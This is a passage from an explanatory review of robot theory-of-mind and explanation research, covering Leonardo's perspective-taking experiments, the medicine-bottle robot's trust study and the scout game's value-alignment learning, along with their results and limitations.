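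The copy based on the teacher's view now supported the rule "press any button", while the copy based on Leonardo's own view supported "press the buttons we can both see". Leonardo checked what remained to be done under the teacher's rule, found the two blue buttons, and pointed to one with a questioning expression. The teacher took down the barrier and confirmed that the blue buttons were part of the task. If she had said no, Leonardo would have kept the rule based on its own view.

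Asking matters because perspective taking assumes that the teacher knows only what the robot has watched her see. A teacher might know about the blue buttons from before the robot was watching and want them left off, but Leonardo's filter would treat her like a teacher who had never seen them.

### Simulating a person instead of weighing explanations

*An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots* (Breazeal, Gray and Berlin, 2009) used the same design to infer goals. The design follows simulation theory, the idea in psychology that people understand others by running their own mental processes as if they were in the other person's place.

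Leonardo first maps a person's movement onto its own body and finds the closest match among the movements it can make. Its software links each action to the conditions it requires and the result it should produce. Unlocking a box, for example, makes it possible to open it and take out the cookies. Leonardo plans its own actions by working backwards from a goal to the steps, and interprets someone else's by working forwards from the step it has observed, using its estimate of that person's beliefs. If someone reaches for the lock on a box and believes the box contains cookies, Leonardo infers that they want cookies. It then uses its own beliefs to work out where the cookies really are.

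Leonardo settles on one goal and keeps one version of what the person believes, whereas inverse planning weighs every combination of goal and belief. In the sugar and salt example, a robot built like Leonardo would have no obvious way to represent the chance that Ana's flatmate had told her about the swap, or that she reached for the wrong jar by mistake. In return, the robot can interpret people with the software it already uses to act, and fast enough to respond while they are still moving. It may struggle to interpret someone who does a task in a way the robot never would.

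Leonardo does use Bayes' rule to choose between the rules it might learn from a demonstration, so the contrast with Bayesian inference is only partial. Breazeal and colleagues also expected that in more complex settings the robot would need to track several possible goals and assign each a probability.

### The same lessons for people and a robot

In *Perspective Taking*, Berlin, Gray and colleagues (2006) tested whether people would draw the same conclusions from an ambiguous demonstration. They taught 41 participants four tasks with foam blocks. Twenty watched a teacher who sat opposite them, and 21 saw still images of the same demonstrations with no teacher present.

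In the first task, the teacher put pegs into the holes of every block except a blue one, which a barrier hid from the teacher but not from the participant. In the second, the teacher marked the red and green blocks in the teacher's own part of the table and ignored the participant's blocks. The shapes of the marked blocks could also explain the teacher's choice. In the last two tasks, the teacher built a row of building-like shapes and then the word "LiT", and participants had to make "the same thing". They could build the figure to face them as the original had faced the teacher, or copy how it looked from their own seat, which made the word read backwards.

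| Task | Rule from the teacher's view | Rule from the learner's view | Choices with a teacher (teacher's view / learner's view / other) | Choices with images only (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pegs | Fill all the holes | Fill all but the blue block | 6 / 1 / 13 | 1 / 12 / 8 |
| Markers | Mark red and green blocks | Mark certain shapes | 16 / 0 / 4 | 7 / 12 / 2 |
| Buildings | Turn the figure round | Copy its appearance | 12 / 8 / – | 0 / 21 / – |
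| "LiT" | Turn the word round | Copy its appearance | 14 / 6 / – | 0 / 21 / – |

The physical robot was not dexterous enough for these tasks, so a simulated Leonardo learned them from a person who moved virtual blocks with a mouse. It chose the rule from the teacher's view in all four tasks when perspective taking was on, and the other rule each time when it was off. Its choice always matched the most popular one among the corresponding group of people.

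That agreement is weaker than it sounds. In the peg task, only six of the 20 people with a teacher followed the most popular rule. Thirteen others followed various rules, including some about the number or arrangement of blocks, which the robot could not represent. The robot's preference was also partly built in. It still considered "all but blue" when perspective taking was on, but its programmers had set it to prefer rules based on the teacher's view. They had designed the architecture before the human study, but expanded the kinds of rules it could consider to fit these tasks. In the simulation, the teacher saw exactly what a virtual camera showed, so the robot did not have to estimate a real person's view.

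The human results suggest that a teacher's presence changes what people learn, but the two groups also differed in other ways. People with a teacher rebuilt the task with blocks, while the others picked the best match from a set of images. Picking a match may itself encourage people to copy appearances, which could help explain why all 21 did so in the last two tasks.

### Helping someone who is looking in the wrong place

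Breazeal and colleagues also turned the Sally-Anne test into a test of helping. An experimenter puts cookies in one box and chips in another, then locks both, while a participant and an actor working for the experimenters watch. The actor leaves the room, and the experimenter swaps the contents. The actor then returns and tries to open the box that used to hold the cookies. The participant has a packet of each food and may hand over one. Handing over the chips would be a mistake, because the actor still thinks the box holds cookies.

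Twenty people took part without speaking to their partner. Leonardo faced the same situations, but it could not pick up the packets, so it used a remote control to open one of two small boxes near the actor. The experimenters also tested it without the remote control, so it could help only by pointing.

| Situation | People who offered the right food (of 20) | People who offered the wrong food | What Leonardo did without the remote control |
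|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 16 | 2 | Nothing |
| Actor missed the swap | 14 | 3 | Pointed to where the food was |
| Actor missed the swap and was after a key | 13 | 0 | Pointed to the right key |
| Two actors: the one who missed the swap | 14 | 0 | Pointed to where the food was |
| Two actors: the one who saw the swap | 13 | 4 | Nothing |

With the remote control, Leonardo opened the right box in all five situations. Without it, doing nothing was reasonable in the first and last situations, because the actor was already at the right box. Most of the remaining people helped with gestures, such as pointing to the right box or key.

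The task with keys required the longest chain of inference. The cookies and chips were in separate padlocked boxes. The key to the cookie box lay in plain view on the table, and the key to the chip box was inside a third box. After the experimenter secretly swapped the food, the actor came back and tried to open the third box. Leonardo had to infer that the actor wanted the key inside in order to open the original chip box and get chips. The chips were now in the other box, so Leonardo pointed to the key on the table.

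The situation with two actors provides the best evidence that Leonardo used its estimates of belief. Both actors tried to open the same box, but only one had seen the swap, so they wanted different things. Leonardo opened a different small box for each. A robot that always offered what was in the box, or always offered what used to be there, would have failed one of them.

Leonardo's perfect record does not show that it understood people better than the participants did. Several participants had trouble remembering where the food was and who had seen what, and some offered the wrong food even when the actor's belief was true. Leonardo had much less trouble keeping track because ten motion-capture cameras followed reflective markers on the objects and on the actors' headbands and gloves to within millimetres. This brought the task closer to the ready-made description that Scassellati had called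 trivial, although the robot still had to work out who had seen each event. Breazeal and colleagues report one outcome for each situation but not the number of attempts, so the results do not show how often Leonardo would fail.

### Trust remained untested

None of these experiments measured whether people trusted Leonardo more because it could take their perspective. The participants in the human studies worked with another person or looked at images, and never met the robot. The people Leonardo helped were actors who knew the script.

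Breazeal and colleagues argue that a robot's inferences need to "make intuitive sense to people". This may well be necessary for trust, but a robot can make sense to people and still be wrong. Leonardo's signals of uncertainty could help more specifically with calibrating trust. When Leonardo's confidence in its best rule falls below 0.5, the robot keeps glancing between the teacher and the object it is handling. A teacher who noticed this could watch more closely at those moments and relax at others.

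The same glances and raised ears might also make Leonardo seem attentive whether or not it understood anything. To separate the two effects, experimenters could keep its expressions the same while switching perspective taking on and off, and record whether teachers stepped in when it was about to make a mistake.

### Learning about others through self-observation

Leonardo's designers wrote its rules for what people can see and how actions lead to goals. A robot could instead learn these connections from data, as ToMnet did, but other people's beliefs are rarely available as training examples. Bianco and Ognibene (2022) propose in *Robot Learning Theory of Mind through Self-Observation* that a robot learn from its own beliefs. When the robot searches for an object, its software already holds an estimate of where the object might be. The robot can record that estimate alongside its movements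 and train a neural network to predict the estimate from the movements. It can then use the network to infer what another person believes, without simulating that person's actions with its own control system.

They tested this on simulated agents in small grid worlds, without a physical robot or human participants. Each agent looked for a target among three identical-looking distractors and could see only the squares near it. One network learned to predict the agent's target and next move, while another also learned to predict the agent's beliefs. After training on 25 maps, the second network identified the target 69.5% of the time, against 67.6% for the first. The difference could be larger when the agent had not yet seen its target. In those cases, after training on 15 maps, the second network was right 58% of the time and the first 51%. With five training maps, however, the second network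 did slightly worse overall, and with 300 it did slightly worse when the agent had not yet seen its target.

A network trained on a robot's own behaviour might also misread anyone who behaves differently. Bianco and Ognibene tested this with agents that planned less thoroughly and took up to four times as long to find the target. Both networks were somewhat less accurate with these agents. For the least thorough planners, the benefit of learning about beliefs was under one percentage point after 25 training maps and had disappeared after 120. The agents still used the same kind of planner as the observer, so people would probably be a harder test.

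## The medicine-bottle robot: learning a skill and explaining it

A person opening a child-safe medicine bottle presses down on the cap while turning it, but on video this may look just like turning an ordinary cap. A robot that copies only the visible movement will turn the cap without unlocking it.

In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) taught a robot to open medicine bottles using demonstrations by people who wore a force-measuring glove. They then tested whether people trusted the robot more when they could see how it chose its actions, a question the Leonardo experiments had left open.

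### Matching a gripper to a hand

The glove recorded 26 forces on the palm and fingers, along with the pose of the hand. Of the 64 demonstrations, 29 used a bottle with an ordinary cap, 23 used one with a cap that opens only if the person pushes and twists it, and 12 used one with a cap that the person has to pinch at certain points while twisting. The researchers divided each recording into labelled actions such as "grasp", "push" and "twist".

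The robot, a two-armed model called Baxter, has a gripper instead of a hand and senses far less than a person does. It works with four numbers, one for the gripper's position and three for force. To learn from the demonstrations, it needs a way to match human sensations to its own sensor readings.

One neural network compresses the 80 numbers that describe a person's hand into a code of eight, and learns to reconstruct the original numbers from the code so that little information is lost. A second network converts the robot's four numbers into the same kind of code. To train this second network, the researchers had the robot perform actions under supervision, kept the readings from those that worked, and paired them with human readings from the same action. Training reduces the error ½(*z*ᵣ − *z*ₕ)², where *z*ᵣ is the robot's code and *z*ₕ is the matching human code. A third network uses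 the code and the current action to estimate how likely a human demonstrator would be to take each possible action next.

Together these networks form the haptic (touch-related) model. When Baxter presses on a cap, the model estimates what a person's hand would feel in the same situation and predicts what that person would do next. Leonardo's software made the opposite conversion, from a person's movements to the robot's own.

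This is theory of mind only in a very thin sense. The software predicts a demonstrator's next action but has no variables for what the demonstrator wants or believes. In *Feeling the Force*, a 2017 paper on an earlier version of the robot, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues classed their method as behavioural cloning. The researchers also designed each of the robot's movements and matched it to a human action, so the robot could not discover a new way to grip or turn a cap. The robot in *Mirroring without Overimitation* (2018) had more freedom because it tried to reproduce the forces on the medicine bottle instead of the demonstrated actions, and it opened the bottle with different movements from the demonstrator's.

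### A grammar of actions

The haptic model uses only the current action and forces. It has no record of earlier steps, so it can fail to identify the right next step in a long task. After a twist, for example, the robot may need to pull the cap off or let go and grip it again, depending on what it has already done.

To supply this memory, Edmonds and colleagues treated each demonstration as a sentence whose words are actions. An algorithm used these sentences to build a grammar, a set of rules that gives each permitted sequence a probability. A very small grammar might be "grasp, then push (60%) or pinch (40%), then twist, then pull". To choose a grammar *G* for the demonstrated sequences *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, which together make up *X*, the algorithm looks for a high value of

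*P*(*G* | *X*) ∝ exp(−α‖*G*‖) × Π *P*(*x*ᵢ | *G*)

‖*G*‖ is the size of the grammar, and α sets how strongly the algorithm favours small grammars. The product favours rules that make the 64 demonstrations likely, while the first term penalises memorising them all. Because the rules can combine in new ways, the grammar can also generate sequences that nobody demonstrated.

The grammar, in turn, takes no account of what the gripper senses. The 2017 robot combined the two sources by multiplying their probabilities:

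*P*(next action) ∝ *P*(next action | all actions so far, *G*) × *P*(next action | current action, forces)

Suppose the robot has just grasped a cap and is using the small grammar above. The haptic model gives "push" a probability of 0.1 and "pinch" 0.6, values from a longer example in Edmonds's (2021) dissertation, *Learning How and Why*. Multiplying these by the grammar's probabilities gives 0.06 for pushing and 0.24 for pinching, so pinching is four times as likely, even though the grammar alone favoured pushing. If the haptic model had favoured pulling next, the grammar would have ruled it out, because no permitted sequence goes directly from "grasp" to "pull".

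The 2019 robot applied the same idea to whole sequences. Its parser, a program that fits a sequence to a grammar, searched the permitted sequences for the one that best matched both the grammar and the haptic predictions. After each action, the parser discarded any sequence that did not match what the robot had just done.

### How often the bottles opened

Edmonds's team tested the grammar alone, the haptic model alone and the combined system 31 times each on five bottles. Three were the bottles from the demonstrations. The other two were new, one with an ordinary cap and one with a push-and-twist lock of a different size and shape.

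The combined system did best on every bottle, and its overall advantage over the grammar or the haptic model alone was statistically significant. The grammar and the haptic model did about equally well overall, but the haptic model did better on the pinch-and-twist bottle, where touch matters most. The haptic model did much worse on new bottles than on similar familiar ones, because the new caps produced different forces, while the grammar did about as well on both.

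The 2017 tests illustrate how large such differences can be. The table shows how often the earlier robot opened each bottle, including attempts with extra or wrong actions. Each percentage comes from roughly 20 attempts.

| Bottle | Grammar only | Haptic model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cap, demonstrated | 65% | 22% | 78% |
| Push and twist, demonstrated | 39% | 35% | 83% |
| Pinch and twist, demonstrated | 11% | 12% | 35% |
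| Push and twist, new | 57% | 43% | 93% |
| Push and twist at least twice, new | 30% | 17% | 61% |

The pinch-and-twist bottle was hard because the robot could not tell which lock it faced before touching the cap. It therefore chose its first action from the grammar, and that action was a pinch only about 15% of the time, reflecting how often people had pinched in the demonstrations. Edmonds and colleagues report that the robot opened the bottle whenever it started with a pinch. Someone who knew this could have watched the first action and stepped in if it was not a pinch.

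Tasks like this are still difficult for robots. The system in *Code as Tactile Supervisor* (2026) uses a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model) to turn a rough human demonstration into a plan, then adjusts its movements by touch. It can work out the press, twist and release needed to open a cap. Across six real-world tasks, it succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, compared with 21.7% for the better of two comparison systems.

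### Five ways of presenting the same robot

For the trust experiment, Edmonds and colleagues analysed the answers of 150 students, with 30 in each of five groups. Everyone watched the same two videos, in which the robot opened a medicine bottle once and failed to open it once. One group saw only the videos. The others also saw one of these explanations:

- a symbolic display, which showed the planner's sequence of actions as the robot carried it out
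- a haptic display, which showed the gripper changing from green to red as the force on it increased
- both displays together
- a short text after each video, saying, for example, that the robot had succeeded because it pushed the cap three times and twisted it twice

The researchers wrote the texts themselves, based on the robot's action plan, while the displays came directly from the robot's software. All of these explanations covered how the robot performed a fixed task. The explanations in the scout game, described in the next section, instead cover what the robot inferred about a person's priorities.

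Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted or believed that the robot could open a medicine bottle. Next, they watched a new, successful attempt without explanation. The video stopped after each action, and they predicted the robot's next action from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Explanation | Average trust rating | Next actions predicted correctly |
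|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |
| Haptic display | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Symbolic display | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Both displays | 82.6 | 64.4% |

The groups that saw the symbolic display, alone or with the haptic one, gave significantly higher trust ratings than the groups that saw no explanation or a text summary. Neither the haptic display alone nor the text summary raised trust significantly. Adding the haptic display to the symbolic one made almost no difference to either measure.

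These results are less certain than the averages suggest. Edmonds and colleagues used the usual threshold of 0.05 for each comparison, but five groups make ten pairs, so at least one difference is more likely to appear by chance. A strict correction would lower the threshold to 0.005. None of the differences in trust would then be significant, since their p-values run from 0.019 to 0.030, but both symbolic groups would still predict significantly better than the group with no explanation. The symbolic and haptic groups also did not differ significantly in trust, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that one display is better than the other.

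### Higher ratings and better predictions

Everyone watched the same attempts, so differences in the robot's performance cannot explain the differences in trust. But this also means the robot was no more reliable for the people who rated it ten points higher. Their trust was better calibrated only if the other participants had trusted the robot too little.

The experiment cannot show whether they had. All the participants had seen the robot succeed once and fail once, and every group's average was above 70. The question was about "a medicine bottle" in general, but the combined system's success rate in the 2017 tests ranged from 35% to 93% depending on the bottle, so no single rating could be right for all of them. A better test of calibration would have participants give a separate rating for each type of cap, or let them decide when to take over. In this experiment, they had no decision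 to make and lost nothing if the robot failed.

The prediction test comes closer to measuring whether people understood the robot. Participants who had seen the symbolic display predicted nearly two-thirds of the actions correctly after it was removed. They may have learned how the robot sequences its actions. The test may also have been easier for them, because the symbolic display had already shown them the kinds of action they had to predict, while the haptic display had shown only forces. The test used a successful attempt, so it could not measure whether anyone had learned to recognise a coming failure.

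Edmonds and colleagues treat prediction accuracy as a second measure of trust, assuming that people trust a machine more when they can predict it. Their own results cast doubt on this, since people who read the text summaries predicted the robot significantly better than people who had no explanation, but gave slightly lower trust ratings. A robot can also be predictable but untrustworthy, for example if it always crushes the medicine bottle. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) uses people's predictions to measure how well they understand a robot, which seems a more natural interpretation. It also proposes showing people examples of the robot behaving badly, so that they learn more than what a good attempt looks like.

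In an experiment reported in *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024), making a robot more predictable raised people's trust in its performance but did not significantly raise their moral trust in it. Making its behaviour easier to explain raised both.

The higher ratings may have another explanation. Edmonds and colleagues suggest that the symbolic display "likely evokes a sense that the robot actively makes rational decisions". If so, part of its effect may have come from people attributing a mind to the robot, and a convincing animation unconnected to the robot's software, which the study did not test, might have worked just as well.

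They also conclude that the parts of a robot that most increase trust are not necessarily those that most improve its performance. The pinch-and-twist bottle supports this, because the haptic model helped more than the grammar there, yet the haptic display did little for trust. Across all five bottles, though, the two parts performed about equally well. Whichever part performs better, a viewer may be reassured by a sensible plan to push, twist and pull while the gripper is pressing too lightly to release the lock.

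### Ratings, understanding and reliance in later studies

*Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) recommended that researchers judge a robot's explanations with both a trust questionnaire and a measure of behaviour, such as reliance. Rosenthal and Carter (2020) did this in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*. Their participants supervised a robot while doing a task of their own, so the researchers could see how willing they were to leave the robot unwatched. At first, participants given an explanation of what the robot would do concentrated more on their own task than those given none. The difference faded as both groups saw more of the robot, and the questionnaires did not detect these changes in trust.

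In that study, the explanation changed how much people relied on the robot, though the ratings didn't show it. The explanation seems to have made up for a lack of experience with the robot. Whether this was an improvement depends on whether the robot needs watching, because ignoring one that does is overtrust.

Explanations can also help people work out what went wrong. In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) showed 186 people videos of a robot failing to put a screw in a tray. In the first version, the robot said only that it could not complete the task. In the second, it named the step that had failed, and in the third, it detected the problem early and gave the cause. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 3.66 for the first version, 4.08 for the second and 4.47 for the third, even though the robot failed every time.

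When the cause was an empty screw bin, 24% of people who heard no reason identified it, compared with 38% of those who heard which step had failed and 63% of those who heard the cause. But 52% of those told only that the robot could not detect a screw wrongly concluded that it had missed screws in the bin, compared with 5% of those who heard no reason. They might have checked the camera instead of refilling the bin, though LeMasurier and colleagues did not measure what people would do next.

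Other studies found changes mainly in how people perceived a robot or system:

- In *Explain yourself!*, Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues (2022) had two simulated robots play a board game. The one that explained its moves seemed more lively and human-like, but not more competent.
- Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people work with a robot that made mistakes. They rated it more highly when it showed that it was aware of them.
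- In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), which tested explanations of an optimisation system on 213 people, pictures, rules and ordinary language all raised trust scores by similar amounts.

The last result suggests that the text in the medicine-bottle experiment may have failed because it was brief and came after the video, not because it was text.

Studies of AI advice have measured more directly whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where the AI disagreed with a person's first choice. Among people with no experience of AI, those given text explanations switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time when it was right and 73% when it was wrong. The explanations persuaded them but hardly helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. For people with experience, the figures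 were 51% and 37%, so they rejected more of the bad advice but also more of the good.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites research that may account for this. People in that research took being given an explanation as a general sign of competence instead of judging what the explanation said. Something similar may happen with robots. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a family healthcare robot contradicted a person's memory. Participants tended to follow the robot whether it was more or less open about how it worked, and many did so even when they suspected a malfunction.

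An explanation can also be a poor guide to what a robot will do. The symbolic display showed the plan that Baxter was using to choose its actions. Some newer robots write out their reasoning in words before they move, but this reasoning may be much less closely tied to their actions. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) examined one such system and found that about 76% of the intentions it wrote down came with no detectable motion. Correcting the written reasoning did not significantly change how often the robot completed its tasks.

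Telling people how often a robot succeeds may be a more direct way to calibrate trust. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, recruited 112 people online and showed them real test results for 16 household tasks, including moving a carrot from a sink to a plate. Participants reported more trust and confidence when the success rate was higher. They also valued descriptions of how the robot might fail, which could tell them what to watch for. The study presented some of the test results as the robot's own estimates. A robot in someone's home would have to make such estimates itself, and they could be wrong.

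Explanations might also work better if they changed with the person's level of trust. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested this with AI advice, giving people reasons for the advice when their trust was low and reasons against it when their trust was high. The supporting reasons reduced underreliance, and the opposing ones reduced overreliance. The medicine-bottle robot might tell a person whose trust is high that it has started with a push and will probably fail if the cap needs a pinch.

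## The scout game: learning a commander's priorities from feedback

The medicine-bottle robot explained how it carried out a fixed task. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) studies simulated robots that first had to work out what a person wanted, and tests whether the robots' explanations helped the person teach them.

In the scout game, three scouts look for a safe route across a grid of 20 by 20 squares, seeing only what is near them. On the way they can save time, investigate devices that may be bombs, explore more of the map or collect gold. A human commander sees how much each of these four goals matters, as percentages that add up to 100, but the scouts do not. In each round, every scout proposes a route, and the commander accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the scout makes a new plan and follows it without asking again, so the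 commander cannot steer it by rejecting every route but one.

Yuan and colleagues call their aim value alignment. The phrase has much broader uses, but here it mostly means that the scouts' estimates of the four percentages match the commander's. The researchers assigned the percentages themselves, so they could check the scouts' estimates.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people do a task as they would if no robot were watching. A commander who knows that the scouts are learning may behave differently. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model this situation as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward:

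*R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ)

Here *s* is the situation, *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ represents what the person cares about. Only the person knows θ, while the robot starts with a prior over its possible values. The robot therefore has a reason to learn θ, and the person has a reason to teach it. The robot should satisfy the person's desires rather than adopt them as its own, so if it learns that Ana wants coffee, it should bring her some.

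One of their examples shows why good teaching can differ from doing the task well. A person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that assumes she is acting as she would alone would see two staples, conclude that she prefers them, and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

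Researchers now often call these assistance games. In the human study from *AssistanceZero* (2025), for instance, people build a structure in the video game Minecraft with an assistant that cannot see the intended design. The best pair of strategies for the person and the assistant is usually too hard to compute while they work, so Yuan and colleagues gave their scouts a simpler method with two fixed levels of reasoning.

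Yuan and colleagues also decided that the scouts should always propose the plan they currently rate best. A scout could learn more by proposing a plan without being able to predict the commander's response, but the researchers thought such proposals would make the scouts seem unreliable, so they accepted slower learning in the hope of protecting trust.

### Two levels of reasoning about feedback

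The scouts store their estimate of the commander's priorities as four weights, written together as θ̄. Each weight starts at 0.25. For each proposal *i*, the software simulates plans with and without the proposed route and compares how they would do on the four goals. Let *d*ᵢ be the list of four differences. At the first level, the scouts assume that the commander accepts a proposal with probability

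*p*ᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₁ θ̄ · *d*ᵢ))

The product θ̄ · *d*ᵢ multiplies each difference by its weight and adds the results, which gives the total benefit of including the route. This is noisily rational choice between two options, and β₁ sets how reliably the commander picks the better one. The scouts then shift the weights in the direction that makes the commander's actual answers more likely:

θ̄ ← θ̄ + η*g*(*m*), where *g*(*m*) = β₁ Σ (*m*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) *d*ᵢ

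The feedback *m* consists of three answers, with *m*ᵢ equal to 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. After each step, the software adjusts the weights if necessary so that none is negative and they add up to 1. An answer the scouts did not expect moves the weights further than one they expected.

The second level assumes that the commander knows how first-level scouts learn, and chooses answers that will bring their estimate closer to the true weights, θ*. The probability of giving feedback *m* is then

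*q*(*m*) ∝ exp(−β₂ ‖θ̄ + η*g*(*m*) − θ*‖²)

The term between the double bars is the distance that would remain between the scouts' new estimate and the truth. The larger β₂ is, the more reliably the commander chooses the most helpful feedback. Three proposals allow eight possible sets of answers, and the scouts compare the set they received with the other seven. People do something similar when they hear that a drink is "warm" and infer that it is not hot, because the speaker would otherwise have said so. This comparison adds another term to the update:

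θ̄ ← θ̄ + η*g*(*m*) + 2β₂η² (*g*(*m*) − *E*[*g*])

*E*[*g*] is the average of *g* over all eight sets, weighted by *q*. Since the scouts do not know θ*, they use the result of the first-level update in its place. The second level is a form of second-order theory of mind, because the scouts reason about what the commander thinks they will learn.

### One round with numbers

Suppose the commander cares mostly about time. Scout 1 proposes a detour to collect gold, which would gain one unit of resources but lose one unit of time. Scout 2 proposes a shortcut, which would gain one unit of time but lose one of exploration. Scout 3 proposes investigating a device, which would gain one unit of bomb investigation but lose one of time. The commander accepts the shortcut and rejects the other two proposals.

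Let β₁ = 1, η = 0.1 and β₂ = 10. All four weights are equal, so the gain and loss in each proposal cancel out, and the scouts give each a 0.5 probability of acceptance. When the commander rejects the detour for gold, the first-level rule multiplies the detour's differences by 0.1 × (0 − 0.5), or −0.05. The weight on time rises by five percentage points, and the weight on resources falls by five.

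| | Time | Bombs | Exploration | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Gold detour rejected | +5 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Short cut accepted | +5 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Device check rejected | +5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate after first level | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Second-level change | +24.6 | −8.2 | −8.2 | −8.2 |
| New estimate | 64.6% | 11.8% | 11.8% | 11.8% |

If Scout 1 now proposed another detour for gold, the scouts would expect only a 37% chance that the commander would accept, so they would learn less from a second rejection than from the first. The second level has more than doubled the effect of the commander's three answers. This helps if the commander was trying to teach the scouts, but could mislead them otherwise.

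### Should a robot assume that it is being taught?

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) argue for making this assumption. A person and a robot have stacked one block on another and are building one of two shapes. The next block has to go at the side for the first shape, but can go equally well at the side or on top for the second. Suppose the person wants the first shape, but the robot starts with a 30% probability that she does. When she puts a block at the side, a robot that assumes she is only trying to build her shape raises that probability to 46%. It still considers the second shape more likely, so it finishes the wrong one.

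If this robot starts below one third, no move the person can make at that point will stop it from building the wrong shape. A robot that assumes she is teaching can reason that if she had wanted the second shape, she would have made that clear by putting the block on top. Lazarski and Fisac argue that such a robot gives people more control, because it responds more strongly to what they do.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, reached a more cautious conclusion. They proved, for a broad class of games with a shared payoff, that wrongly assuming a person is teaching is never better than wrongly assuming they are not. They also tested both assumptions on demonstrations that 60 people gave in simple grid puzzles. Even when people were trying to teach, the robot that assumed teaching did slightly, but not significantly, worse. They found evidence that this was partly because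 people differ in how much they teach.

The scouts' learning method comes from *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), where it worked better with human teachers than it did in the scout game. Participants saw what a simulated learner believed about a small map and chose the most helpful of ten examples to show it. A learner that assumed the examples were chosen to teach it learned significantly more than one that did not. When the examples were random, the assumption did not help, probably because the learner read too much into them.

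These results suggest that the assumption works best when people know what the learner believes and have clear ways to correct it. The scout experiment did not test this directly, because the scouts used both levels of reasoning with every participant.

### What the scouts and the commanders learned

Yuan and colleagues analysed the games of 135 students in three groups of 45. The first group saw only the proposed routes. The second also saw a brief reason, such as that a route was among the best for saving time. The third saw both of these and a fuller explanation, which covered the drawbacks of each route and how the scouts' estimate of the commander's priorities was changing. The software adapted the form of its explanations to participants' satisfaction ratings.

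To measure the scouts' learning, the researchers compared the scouts' ranking of the four goals with the commander's, using Kendall's tau. This correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Four goals make six pairs, and if there are no ties, a tau of 0.2 means that 60% of pairs are in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

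| Group | Scouts' ranking against the true one (tau) | Equivalent share of pairs in the right order | Average length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 0.2 | 60% | 20.8 minutes |
| Brief explanation | 0.4 | 70% | 22.5 minutes |
| Full explanation | 0.5 | 75% | 32.3 minutes |

The scouts' estimates settled by about a quarter of the way through the game, or about four of around 16 rounds and a dozen answers. That is fast, but even the best group's scouts would still have had about one in four pairs of priorities in the wrong order.

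The scouts used the same learning rule in every group, so the differences seem to have come from the feedback. People who knew why a scout had proposed a route apparently gave answers that revealed more about their priorities. A brief reason was enough, since the scouts did not learn significantly better in the full-explanation group. One weakness is that the researchers excluded 13 participants as outliers based on their alignment results, which were the outcome being studied. Seven of them were in the full-explanation group.

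Yuan and colleagues also asked participants to estimate the scouts' current priorities by moving four sliders. People who saw only proposals were no better at this at the end of the game than at the start. Both explanation groups improved, and the full-explanation group did best in the second half. Its estimates settled by halfway through the game, while the brief-explanation group's took until three-quarters of the way through. This advantage is to be expected, because the full explanations described changes in the priorities participants had to estimate. Still, understanding the scouts better did not lead people to teach them significantly better. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people may have been too busy with the rest of the game to use the extra detail, or that the eight possible sets of answers were too few for it to matter.

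The second level of reasoning assumes that the commander knows the scouts' current estimate, but people who saw only the proposals, without the sliders, had trouble working it out. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a model of what the person thinks the robot believes. Its simulated human keeps 100 guesses about the robot's beliefs, gives more weight to those that best predict the robot's actions, and uses them to decide what to teach. In simulated cooking and navigation tasks, the robot learned the human's preferences better than it did with three earlier methods.

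But knowing what the robot believed was not enough to teach it well. Li and colleagues varied how reliably the simulated human chose the best action. The most reliable version worked out the robot's beliefs after about 80 steps, compared with 140 for the next most reliable, but the robot learned less about the simulated human's preferences. They suggest that a highly rational person may be less inclined to choose actions that teach. They did not test the method with real people or measure trust.

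### Why trust did not differ

Every five rounds, Yuan and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in the scouts and how likely the scouts' actions were to cause harm. The answers did not differ significantly between the three groups, even though the scouts had learned the commander's priorities better in two of them. In the medicine-bottle experiment, by contrast, people's trust varied although they all saw the same robot.

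Trust may still have differed between the groups. With 45 people in each, a comparison between two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a smaller one. But the result is evidence against the idea that a robot will gain much trust simply by understanding people better and explaining what it has understood.

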